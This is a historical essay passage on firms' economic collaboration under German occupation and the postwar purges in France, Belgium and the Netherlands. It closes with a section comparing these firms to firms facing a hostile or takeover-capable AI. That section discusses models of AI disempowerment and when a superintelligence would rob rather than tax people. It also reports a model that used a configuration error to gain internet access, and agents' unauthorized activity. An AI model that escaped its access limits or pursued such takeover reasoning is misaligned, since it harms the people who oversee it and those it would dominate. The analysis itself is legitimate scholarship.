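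By September 1943 Volkswagen was openly accusing Peugeot's senior managers of "delaying tactics". At a meeting in Paris, Volkswagen's Anton Piëch threatened to have the factory closed. His colleagues also wanted Peugeot to make sections of the V-1 flying bomb, which they called Device 1114 and Piëch described as an accessory for motor vehicles. Peugeot never started producing the parts.

The Germans caused some of the delay themselves. The local armaments office complained that five months had been partly wasted because Volkswagen lacked a proper planning staff and nobody had settled which products Peugeot was to make. The labour draft had also taken many of the toolmakers. The Ta 154, the aircraft for which Peugeot was to make cowlings, had technical problems, and Germany cancelled it in June 1944. Even if Peugeot had cooperated fully, it would have spent a year preparing to make parts for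 an aircraft that never went into regular use.

### The sabotage at Sochaux

On the night of 15 July 1943 the RAF sent 150 bombers against Sochaux. Most of the bombs fell on houses and small businesses behind the works, and the raid killed 125 people. It also destroyed the machine shop and most of the foundry. The management then took its time over rebuilding.

Harry Rée, an agent of the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British sabotage organization, had arrived in the area in May and was in contact with the company before the raid. Their contact became closer after it. Jean-Pierre Peugeot arranged a loan of 100,000 francs to Rée and let his group, which included Peugeot workers, choose the machines whose loss would do most to stop production.

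In a well-known version of the story, Rée gave Peugeot a choice between helping to sabotage the plant and having the RAF bomb it again. The historian M.R.D. Foot wrote that Rée used this threat, but Rée's own account is more guarded, and Lessmann leaves the question open. Later, before an attack on the plant's electricity supply on 3 March 1944, the Allied staff explicitly threatened that bombers would return if the attack failed.

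Fear of another raid would have been a sufficient business reason to cooperate with sabotage. Explosives in a compressor stopped production for weeks, while bombs could destroy a whole workshop and kill people in nearby streets. An owner who cared only about his property might have made the same choice as one who wanted Germany to lose.

On 5 November explosions destroyed compressors in the forge. Saboteurs carried out thirteen more attacks by mid-March, mainly on compressors and transformers. On this point the German records confirm the company's later account. They also show one limit of sabotage, since officials moved production of a gun part from Peugeot to Berliet in Lyon "because of sabotage".

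The Germans brought in hundreds of guards and air-defence troops. On 23 March 1944 the SD, the SS security service, arrested several top managers. The Germans eventually deported six Peugeot directors and the son of the former works manager to concentration camps, where two of the directors were killed. One of the six, Auguste Bonal, had stolen drawings of the V-1 while visiting Volkswagen in August 1943, and Jean-Pierre Peugeot had them passed to Rée.

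The theft of the drawings is much stronger evidence of resistance than a late delivery, because it had no commercial use and Bonal could have been killed for it. The arrests are weaker evidence about the other directors individually, because the SD was holding them more or less as hostages to prevent further attacks. No major attacks followed.

Peugeot therefore passes some of the tests. German complaints from 1942 and 1943 support the claim of obstruction, and the sabotage certainly took place. But Peugeot began stalling two months after the first heavy raid on Renault, and it worked most closely with Rée when Germany was already retreating. This timing looks like calculation, though organized sabotage would also have been harder before a British agent arrived with outside help.

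How much production Germany lost as a result is uncertain. Lessmann notes that Peugeot's low output was not unusual for French industry. Its vehicle output fell only slightly further from the last prewar year's level than Citroën's and Renault's. A large effect on vehicle production is therefore unlikely, unless Citroën and Renault were also holding back. The effect on Volkswagen's special orders was probably greater, but bombing, labour shortages and German mismanagement also affected those orders.

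### What the national figures allow

The double-game defence is difficult to apply to French industry as a whole, because French firms carried out more than 60 percent of the roughly 10 billion marks' worth of German orders that Lemmes counts. These figures exclude the building industry and the departments of Nord and Pas-de-Calais.

Orders worth at most about 4 billion marks went unfilled, for all reasons combined. Many of these had come too late in the occupation, and others were unrealistic from the start. In January 1943 the German procurement office in Paris wrote that until the previous autumn Germany had indiscriminately overloaded French industry with orders, and that hardly anyone had checked whether the factories were suited to the work.

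Lemmes concludes that the figures at least partly refute the argument that firms accepted orders without executing them. The figures can miss some obstruction, since a firm that delivered everything six months late or supplied bad parts still counts as having filled its orders. But the delivery rate rose in 1943, when managers had more reason to slow down, and a widespread slowdown should have lowered it. A few firms could still have delivered almost nothing on particular orders, as Peugeot did, without changing the average much.

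### Jacques Foccart

Jacques Foccart, later a close confidant of Charles de Gaulle, was still doing business with the Organisation Todt when he began organizing a resistance network in the autumn of 1943. He then went underground and became a resistance leader in Normandy. After the war he held the Médaille de la Résistance.

He might have changed his mind as Germany's position worsened, kept up the contracts as cover for the network, or simply gone on earning money while he worked against his customers. Only using the contracts as cover would be a double game in the sense that accused managers meant, and we cannot tell from the dates alone which explanation is right. His resistance work may have been sincere despite the contracts, but it does not explain why he had taken German contracts earlier.

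It therefore makes more sense to judge each decision separately than to look for one motive behind everything a person did. A contract signed in 1941 needs its own explanation, even if the man who signed it was hiding weapons in 1944. Lemmes also finds that owners usually resisted as individuals, without involving their firms, so a director's resistance medal is weak evidence of how fast his factory was working for the Germans. Peugeot was an exception, because its president helped the saboteurs attack his own plant.

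## The postwar prosecution of firms and managers

Managers made most of their claims of a double game while under investigation. After the Liberation, France, Belgium and the Netherlands all set out to punish economic collaboration. In Belgium, military prosecutors and judges did this under the penal code. France and the Netherlands also had criminal courts, but they held a separate purge of business in which, according to Luyten, peers rather than magistrates enforced the standard of conduct.

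| Country | Who judged | What they had to decide | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Courts of justice | Whether the defendant had criminally helped the enemy | Prison, confiscation of property |
| France | The interprofessional purge commission (CNIE) and regional committees | Whether someone's conduct at work had served the enemy | Professional sanctions, such as removal from a post |
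| France | Confiscation committees | How much illicit profit a business had made | Confiscation of the profit, fines |
| Belgium | Military courts | Whether a manager had broken article 115 of the penal code | Prison, fines, confiscation, damages |
| Netherlands | Special courts | Whether the defendant had deliberately helped the enemy | Prison |
| Netherlands | Purge boards for business | Whether someone's conduct in business had been acceptable | Professional sanctions |

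Even if a court found that a French manager had committed no crime, the CNIE could remove him from his post and a committee could take part of his firm's earnings.

### The French purge

De Gaulle's regional commissioners acted before there were national rules. Yves Farge requisitioned the Berliet truck works in Lyon, and Jacques Bounin requisitioned the coal mines at Alès. In October 1944 the government issued ordinances on the purge of firms and on illicit profits.

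The CNIE imposed professional sanctions on directors of the Banque de Paris et des Pays-Bas, one of France's leading banks. It also judged managers of the explosives maker Nobel française, whose case went on to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. But some of the people it dealt with had no say in whether their firm worked for Germany. Luyten cites files from early 1947 on a foreman and a shorthand typist in the metal industry. Belgian prosecutors, by contrast, treated economic collaboration as an employers' offence and in principle did not prosecute employees.

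French historians neglected the economic purge for decades. Bergère (2008) presents *L'épuration économique en France à la Libération* as the first book on the subject published in France. Admirers of the employers had complained of injustices, while other writers said that no purge had taken place (*non-épuration*). Joly stated in the title of his study of the Lyon region that the economic purge did exist, "provisionally".

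Low estimates of the purge also need some caution, because *L'Épuration en France* (Rousso, 1992) finds that the sources historians had used seem to have underestimated the purge's scope, especially in the courts. This finding covers the whole purge, however, so it does not show how many industrialists the older counts missed.

### Marius Berliet and Sainrapt et Brice

Marius Berliet had delivered the trucks the Germans ordered. He also had a long-standing quarrel with the CGT unions, which had forced concessions from him in the strikes of 1936. According to Millénaire 3, a Lyon history and policy website, the war made the grievances on both sides resurface. The authorities arrested Berliet on 4 September 1944, and an experiment in workers' democracy began at his factory.

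Marius Berliet's trial seems to have taken place in Lyon from 3 to 8 June 1946, the dates that EHRI's *Juin 1946*, an archive catalogue entry, gives for a file on him and his sons Paul and Jean. The court sentenced him to two years in prison, and he had to live under house arrest in Cannes. His sons also went to prison. The state confiscated his property and placed the company under sequestration, taking control without becoming the permanent owner.

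The Berliet family regained control of its company in 1949, after almost five years. Marius Berliet died that year, and Paul took charge. Louis Renault's family lost its company permanently, although no court ever convicted him. Who finally owned a company therefore depended less on a conviction than on the legal instrument the government had used. An ordinance had made Renault state property, whereas Berliet was under sequestration, which could end.

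The construction firm Sainrapt et Brice also went to trial. Lemmes notes that by then its work inside Germany looked more compromising than the volume of its German orders.

One of the purge's open quarrels over leniency concerned a family firm in public works. German builders had known the firm before the war, and it had sought German orders and contributed to the German war effort. It received light penalties, and the advocate general, Lindon, resigned.

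### What a confiscation could take

The earlier example of the truck manufacturer who sold the German army 100 trucks for 10 million francs in 1941 also shows how a confiscation worked. Suppose he tells the committee that the trucks cost 9 million francs to build, but the committee accepts only 8.5 million. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Francs |
|---|---|
| German turnover | 10,000,000 |
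| Costs the committee accepts | 8,500,000 |
| Assessed profit, which it confiscates | 1,500,000 |
| Fine | 1,500,000 |
| Total demanded | 3,000,000 |
| Reduction of the fine on appeal | 1,000,000 |
| Sum collected | 2,000,000 |

Every 100,000 francs of costs that a businessman could prove reduced the confiscation by the same amount, and perhaps reduced the fine as well. A company with an accounts department was better placed to prove its costs than a scrap dealer who had worked in cash.

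Delay also helped him, because prices rose quickly after the Liberation. If they doubled between the assessment and his payment, his 2 million francs would be worth only 1 million at the prices when he was assessed, less than the profit he had made. If he had invested that profit in machines, he would come out ahead even after paying a fine.

If a manufacturer had sold trucks to the Germans, confiscating his profit without fining him would leave him roughly where he would have been if he had sold them at cost. He would still have his machines and skilled workers. A competitor who had refused the order and lost his staff would be worse off, although he had done nothing wrong.

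### Belgium and article 115

Belgium's government in London gave little thought to economic collaboration when it prepared the postwar trials. Article 115 of the penal code, which covered supplying the enemy, was worded so generally that much depended on how prosecutors read it. Belgian criminal law also did not allow courts to convict a company, so directors stood trial even when the company was the real target.

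A convicted director faced prison, a fine, confiscation of the payment he had received for the work, and damages to the state. Few directors could personally pay sums comparable to the value of their company's business with the Germans, so on 20 September 1945 the government issued a decree-law that allowed courts to make the company contribute. The government had not created rules for sequestrating collaborators' property until January 1945, about four months after most of the country was liberated, which gave anxious owners some time to move their assets.

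Walter Ganshof van der Meersch, the auditor-general, headed the military prosecution service. Luyten's research in the trial files shows that the service made economic cases a priority, put many people and resources into them, and ran them centrally, industry by industry. This contradicts what Belgians have generally believed, that Ganshof neglected these cases. He also rejected a proposal to give employers and trade unions a part in judging them, because he thought that only the state should judge them.

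The surviving members of Alexandre Galopin's committee tried to settle the matter before it reached the courts. They asked the returning government to apply article 115 differently from the way courts had after the First World War, rather than abolish it. The standard would be Galopin's wartime rule that firms could work for Germany but could not produce arms or profiteer. Luyten compares this to regulatory capture, in which those subject to a rule gain too much influence over it.

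The bankers did not get the political deal they wanted. Ganshof denied that they had any right to interpret the criminal law or define the public interest. But in May 1945 the government revised article 115 and wrote part of the Galopin doctrine into it, which narrowed the offence by making some production for Germany easier to defend. The revision also made it punishable for an employer to act against resistance by his workers in the firm, or to call in the Germans to settle a labour dispute. That clause came from the standards of the workers' resistance and concerned how an owner had behaved as an employer rather than what he had sold.

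### How Galopin's rule became the test

In practice, prosecutors mainly pursued industrialists who had gone further than was usual in their trade, for example by accepting a German order that competitors had refused, often at a high profit. Supplying weapons or ammunition was grounds for prosecution whatever competitors had done. Founding a company to meet German demand, starting a new line of products, expanding a plant or raising productivity could also be grounds for prosecution.

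Galopin's advice to share out German orders protected individual directors largely as he had intended, because if every steelmaker had delivered about the same proportion of its output, none had gone beyond what was normal in the industry. His heirs also presented the committee to the prosecutors as united, although Galopin and Baron de Launoit had disagreed, and the common front of the big financial groups and the secretaries-general had broken up in 1942 over the issuing bank.

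De Launoit's case shows how well the test suited big industry. Investigators looked into his wartime conduct, but despite his early enthusiasm for doing business with Germany, his steelworks had delivered no more than the average share there. A prosecutor looking for a firm that had departed from the industry's common practice would have found little evidence of that in his deliveries. His group was among those that kept their position in Belgian industry after the war.

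Comparing firms within a trade treated competitors fairly and took some account of choice, since one firm's refusal proved that another could have refused. But a whole industry could agree to do too much. Nearly half of Belgian steel went to meet German needs, and this comparison could not easily condemn anyone for it.

The Belgian prosecutions favoured companies that had not grown during the occupation. Luyten points out that firms working for Germany sometimes gained access to more advanced German methods, and that prosecutors could count the resulting growth against them. He asks whether the trials slowed the modernization of Belgian industry or reduced competition in it, but nobody has yet measured these effects.

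### The Dutch problem of a standard

The Dutch special courts and purge boards had no equivalent of the Galopin doctrine to accept or reject, and firms had never seen the instructions of 1937. A manager accused of taking German contracts could at most cite the approval of H. M. Hirschfeld's department. Hirschfeld returned to government service after the war as an adviser on Germany and the Marshall Plan.

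Judgment by peers was attractive because someone from the same trade could tell whether refusing German orders would have closed the factory. It also created a conflict of interest, since many people who knew the trade well enough to judge had presumably filled such orders too.

Profit would not have been a much better standard for the boards, because the trades that did the most work for the Germans had not been the most profitable. Some of the people who gained most from the occupation had not supplied the Germans, so a purge of suppliers would have missed them, but a purge based on profits would have spared many shipyards.

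### Why the punishment was so limited

The usual explanation is that all three countries needed their factories for reconstruction, which they did. After the liberation, Belgium joined the Allied supply chain through the port of Antwerp, which also allowed it to import food. Workers made up more than 59 percent of the active population in 1947, and their purchasing power had collapsed. Businessmen argued that investigations and sequestration made trade harder, and that Belgium would handicap its exporters if it was stricter than France or the Netherlands.

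The need for reconstruction explains why governments kept factories open, but not why they spared the people who ran them, since a director was easier to replace than a steelworks. The French state jailed Berliet while his works kept operating, and it took over Renault partly to get production going. Reconstruction is a better explanation for leniency in countries that wanted to leave industry in private hands, such as Belgium, because a conviction there could damage a firm's credit and business contacts.

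The Dutch had a further reason to look ahead, since many of their firms would need German customers again. Lak (2011), in *BECAUSE WE NEED THEM…*, describes a mutual dependence between the Dutch and German economies that went back to the late nineteenth century. Still, the Dutch could trade with Germany in peacetime without excusing those who had supplied its army.

Weak evidence also protected some defendants. Belgian military prosecutors did not have the German records that historians use today. These records show, for instance, that the general secretary of the Vlaams Economisch Verbond, a Flemish employers' association, had been an informant for the occupier. Prosecutors did not know this and never charged the association's leaders, though the investigation led to a change of leadership. In France, Ugine's doubtful sales figures suggest a commission relying on a company's own accounts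 would often have underestimated the company's German business.

The number of firms involved was probably a greater obstacle to prosecution than missing documents. So many French builders had worked on German sites that the courts would have needed years to try them all. Trying only a few invited the complaint that others had done the same.

State complicity made prosecution harder in France. In 1946 Ganshof rejected comparisons with France's leniency because French criminal law made such cases more difficult and the French government had encouraged economic collaboration, whereas, he said, the Belgian government in London had urged restraint. He oversimplified London's position, since Galopin's policy had been approved of there until 1942. But if complicity were the main cause of leniency, Belgium should have punished its industrialists much more severely than France did. Belgium tried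 harder to punish them, but its biggest groups survived intact.

Galopin's successors in the business elite failed to stop the prosecutions but got part of their standard into the law. Some historians think that reformist politicians such as Achille Van Acker, the socialist prime minister, held back on prosecutions to obtain concessions from employers on social security. Luyten doubts this, because the employers who most needed leniency were the least willing to make social concessions, while a different, modernizing group had negotiated the wartime Social Pact with union leaders.

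Ganshof wanted to punish economic collaborators, but he was also a classical liberal who opposed a larger role for the state or the unions in running the economy. In Luyten's reading, showing that ordinary criminal law could deal with guilty businessmen helped to make nationalization look unnecessary.

The Cold War came too late to explain the main decisions. Belgium revised article 115 in May 1945, when the Communist Party was still campaigning for the punishment of big firms, and the Communists left the French and Belgian governments only in 1947. The Cold War is a more plausible explanation for later reversals, such as the dropping of charges against François Lehideux and the return of Berliet, both in 1949, but wider fatigue with the purge may have mattered as much as anti-communism.

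The large number of similar cases and the lack of an agreed standard seem to be the most important of these causes. Both affected all three countries from the start, whatever each country's wartime government had done. Reconstruction and elite influence then gave officials reasons not to look for a stricter standard.

### Were small firms punished and large ones spared?

The strongest evidence for this charge comes from Belgium. The large holding companies had helped shape the rule that prosecutors later applied to everyone, and they could afford to follow it. Mine owners even obtained state compensation for their losses on production for Germany. Small textile mills had no such help and no influence over policy.

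People who started businesses during the occupation were especially exposed to prosecution. Someone who founded a workshop in 1941 and sold everything to the Germans had no prewar output for comparison, so his whole business counted as new activity. An older company could sell far more to Germany and describe it as normal production.

Not all the small defendants were victims of bias. Some new firms existed only to profit from the occupation. A founder who could have stayed out of business had a weaker claim to necessity than the director of an existing works with thousands of employees, so punishing him more severely could be reasonable. The bias lay in treating the same conduct, such as accepting a military order, as a crime when an outsider did it but as ordinary practice when a whole industry had agreed on it.

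The charge that large firms were spared fits the French cases less well. The state imposed its most famous penalty on Renault, the country's largest carmaker, and jailed the head of Berliet, another major truck maker. The CNIE sanctioned bankers. Citroën and Peugeot escaped comparable treatment, however, so a large firm's fate depended on more than its size. Long labour conflicts probably made Renault and Berliet easier to single out than companies with many shareholders and unknown chairmen.

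To settle the question, historians would need to know, for each size of firm, how many had worked for Germany, how many faced proceedings, and how much of each penalty they eventually paid. Luyten suggests tracing the Belgian financial penalties through to payment, because the state often did not enforce them and a large company with good lawyers had more ways than a bankrupt trader to have a fine reduced or postponed.

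## What the record suggests about firms in an AI-dominated economy

Most managers investigated after the Liberation had made decisions that were sensible for their own firms. Similar decisions could arise in an AI-dominated economy, where AI systems make most of the decisions about what is bought, produced and financed. None of the works on AI discussed below uses the record of firms under German occupation, so the comparison is an untested inference from the history.

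### An AI as occupier, and a drift with no conqueror

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might come to hold power over people much as Germany did. It would need goods, and firms could in principle decide whether to supply them. The definition of economic collaboration as cooperation that is at least partly chosen would then apply with few changes.

People could also lose control of the economy gradually, without a conqueror or a hostile AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the sudden AI takeover that most writers on the subject fear. It argues that competition will push firms to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because a company that keeps people in charge of everything will be slower and more expensive than its rivals. As AI replaces human work and judgement, voting and consumer choice lose some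 of their force. Governments and businesses have also had to serve people tolerably well because they needed their labour, and people lose that less visible protection too.

"Collaboration" is the wrong word for what a firm does in such a drift, since there is no occupier to collaborate with. In 1940 firms decided how to deal with the German army after it had arrived, whereas in a drift their own decisions would cause the loss of control. A manager who automated purchasing to save money could contribute to that loss without noticing. The wartime evidence about threats and requisitions therefore has little bearing on a drift, but the evidence about competition between firms is relevant to both.

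### Why a firm might accept the order

Germany got most of what it wanted from firms that had no sympathy with Nazism. Five conditions made this possible, and each could have an equivalent in an economy where an AI held power:

1. **A dominant buyer.** Germany replaced customers that firms had lost. An AI that controlled enough companies could become the only large customer in some trades.
2. **Control of inputs.** The Germans could cut off coal and steel, which was the mildest of their means of pressure. A modern firm could lose electricity, computing power or credit.
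3. **A rival ready to take the order.** A manager who refused could expect a competitor to accept.
4. **A lawful-looking channel.** German orders often came with a ministry's approval and payment in local money. An AI could buy through a registered company, with an ordinary contract and a bank transfer.
5. **Staff to protect.** A German order paid wages, and by late 1943 it could also keep workers from deportation. A manager dealing with an AI would at least have jobs to think about.

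An example with invented figures shows how these conditions can lead firms to a result that none of them wants. Ten identical firms each earn 10 million a year, and an AI offers each an order worth 3 million in extra profit. Every order accepted strengthens the AI and costs each of the ten firms 0.5 million, for instance through higher taxes or lost markets.

| Firms that accept | Profit of a firm that accepts (million) | Profit of a firm that refuses (million) |
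|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0 |
| One | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| Nine | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| All ten | 8.0 | – |

Whatever the others do, a firm is 2.5 million better off if it accepts, because it keeps the whole profit on the order and bears only a tenth of the harm. If all ten therefore accept, each earns 8 million, compared with 10 million if all refuse.

A fine of more than 2.5 million for accepting an order would change the decision, and so would common ownership. If one group owned seven of the ten firms, each order would bring it 3 million and cost it 3.5 million, so it would have a financial reason to refuse. But coordination alone is not enough. Alexandre Galopin's committee could set a common policy for much of Belgian heavy industry, and it used this influence to share out German orders.

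The example also assumes that firms are safe if they all refuse. In Belgium a general refusal might have led to more deportations and the dismantling of factories, and firms facing an AI strong enough to seize their plants couldn't be sure that refusing together was safe either. Another assumption is that the buyer needs all ten firms. If it needs only three, the other seven can refuse without trouble, but their refusal achieves very little. The French builder Hersent was in roughly this position.

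An earlier model deals with the decision to join a common resistance. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, wrote when image generators had just begun to take work from illustrators, and many of their examples date from that moment. In their model, the members of a movement against replacing people with AI decide whether to unite. Uniting costs each member an amount *c* now and raises the movement's chance of winning by Δ*q*. If the movement wins, the member gains *b* in every later period, discounted at a rate *r*. A member supports unity if

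Δ*q* × *b* / (e^*r* − 1) ≥ *c*.

Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 15 and unity raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. At a discount rate of 0.1, the expected gain is about 19, which is more than *c*, so the member joins. At 0.5, the gain is only about 3, so he stays out. Unity also requires everyone's consent, so one impatient member can prevent it.

Park and Tegmark call a member "collaborationist" if he expects to benefit from the other side's victory, which makes *b* negative. He would then refuse to unite even if uniting required no sacrifice. A French manufacturer who disliked the Nazis but hoped to profit in a German-run Europe would fit this definition, but not the historians' narrower one.

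Their term "defeatist" probably describes more of the managers of 1940. A defeatist thinks the other side is so strong that unity hardly matters. If the patient member in the example believes that unity would raise the chance of winning by only one percentage point, his expected gain falls below 1, and he too stays out. Many people who shared H. M. Hirschfeld's belief that the war was already decided supplied Germany without wanting it to win.

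### When a stronger AI would trade, and when it would steal

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks what a hostile AI would do with people who own something it needs. The AI is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can buy it or steal it. The AI buys the zinc if a government can punish theft and people lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it.

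Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish and that people have nowhere to flee. It still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose everything will produce less zinc afterwards. Let *S* be what it gains by taking everything now, *s* the smaller amount it can take in each later period, and *T* what it could take every period by leaving people enough to keep working. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value it gives to next period's zinc relative to today's. It prefers the steady tax if

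δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 20 and *T* is 40, δ must be at least 0.75 for an AI to tax people rather than rob them. An AI that valued next year's zinc at 90 percent of this year's would therefore tax them, while one that valued it at 50 percent would rob them. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that designers who give AI systems only short-term goals to make them safer might make a powerful one more predatory.

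If people can move to a rival AI's territory, the threat of losing them also limits what the local AI takes. Thompson finds that people can bargain even with an AI that has only one chance to rob them. They can produce just enough to live on until it pays in advance, because it cannot steal goods that do not exist yet. The worst outcome therefore requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is impatient.

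The German occupation fits part of this model. Germany left French firms running and took a large share of the country's output, which is also how conquerors profit in Liberman's account. It raised the occupation charge as the war went badly, which one would expect of a ruler who cares less and less about the future. But a losing army also needs more supplies, so the increase is not strong evidence for the model.

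During the occupation, Germany robbed France and paid French manufacturers at the same time, because it paid them with France's own money. Thompson's argument leaves out this possibility because it treats humanity as a single player that the AI either pays or robs. People in Thompson's model can get better terms by withholding their output, but a firm paid in full from other people's taxes has no reason to withhold anything. An AI that could tax a population, or control its central bank, could buy firms' help in the same way. It would still have Thompson's reason not to ruin the country, but it would have much less to fear from a refusal to produce.

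Thompson's argument also depends on human work being worth something to the AI. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI that could make zinc more efficiently than people might still leave the work to them, because its computing capacity would be more useful elsewhere. This holds only if people don't use up resources the AI values more than their zinc. If machines could produce more with a smelter's land and electricity, the AI would lose by leaving them to human owners.

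Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing from people, they could pay it to do them less damage. But it is hard to see what they would pay with if the AI has no use for anything they own.

### Adoption and restraint in 2026

The evidence from 2026 concerns the drift. Companies run by people are selling AI tools to other companies run by people, and none of the evidence shows a firm serving a hostile AI.

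Large firms are handing more work to AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey carried out in May and June. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organization was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent.

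But only 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any effect on their company's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. Firms that expand their use of agents before it has raised their profits may be afraid of falling behind, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. They may also expect the profits to come later, and 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. The answers are self-reported, and McKinsey advises companies on AI.

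The survey also shows that most firms are far from an AI-dominated economy. They most often scale agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which is very different from letting agents decide what the firm buys and finances. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

Competition has affected the developers' own safety promises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a policy that tied more capable models to stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible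 Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July, so the February wording may since have changed.

Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of a manufacturer who expected a rival to take the order he refused. It may still be right, because a pause by one developer could leave the lead to a less careful one. Some builders could likewise have argued against leaving German sites to firms that treated their workers worse.

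OpenAI's conduct that September is evidence on the other side. The company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). It had also paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and using teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences.

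A company in a close race can therefore pause without waiting for its rivals. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the training pause as brief and reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it could withstand a delay that might ruin a smaller developer. After a series of security incidents, it also had commercial and legal reasons to be careful. A delay of some weeks is weak evidence of what a company would do if restraint meant permanently losing its market.

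### What would be different for firms

Germany had too few officials to run French industry itself, so it had to bargain with local managers and with Vichy. An AI that could operate factories with its own machines would not have to bargain with anyone. A manager who refused to work with it would lose his job while doing the AI very little harm.

That point has not come. In the McKinsey survey, 39 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce in the coming year, but the share who had expected cuts a year earlier was about double the share who then reported them. While an AI still depended on people to build its power plants and repair its machines, they could seriously harm it by refusing to do that work. Refusal would therefore be most effective early, when managers would have the least evidence that the AI was dangerous.

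Managers would also be less likely to fear a trial. From late 1942, a French or Belgian manager had reason to expect that the Allies would win and that someone would examine his contracts. If an AI took power permanently, no returning government would put the AI's suppliers on trial, and Kulveit and colleagues think a gradual loss of control could be just as hard to reverse. In the example of the ten firms, a fine works only if managers expect someone to collect it. Any penalty would have to take effect while people could still enforce the law, before the harm was obvious. The law would also need clearer wording than article 115 of the Belgian penal code.

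Such a law would be even harder to write in the case of a gradual drift, because there would be no enemy to identify in it. A legislature could still limit which decisions a firm may hand to an AI, or make directors liable for them. Firms that wanted to keep people in charge would have a reason to support either rule, since it would also bind their competitors.

Finally, a supplier might not know whom it was working for. A builder on the Atlantic Wall could see who his customer was, and Ougrée's managers had ample opportunity to recognize the disguised order for shell billets. A company renting computing power to an AI, however, might see only a business name and a payment. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. Those agents were not buying anything, but these cases suggest that an organization cannot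 always detect an AI's activity on its own.

A firm that cannot find out who its customer is has not chosen to collaborate, but one that avoids finding out is harder to excuse. General-purpose products would make it easy not to ask. In Belgium the limits on acceptable work shifted within a year, although everyone knew who the customer was, and computing power has even more innocent uses than steel. A legal duty to establish who controls a customer, like the one banks have in many countries, would make ignorance a weaker defence.
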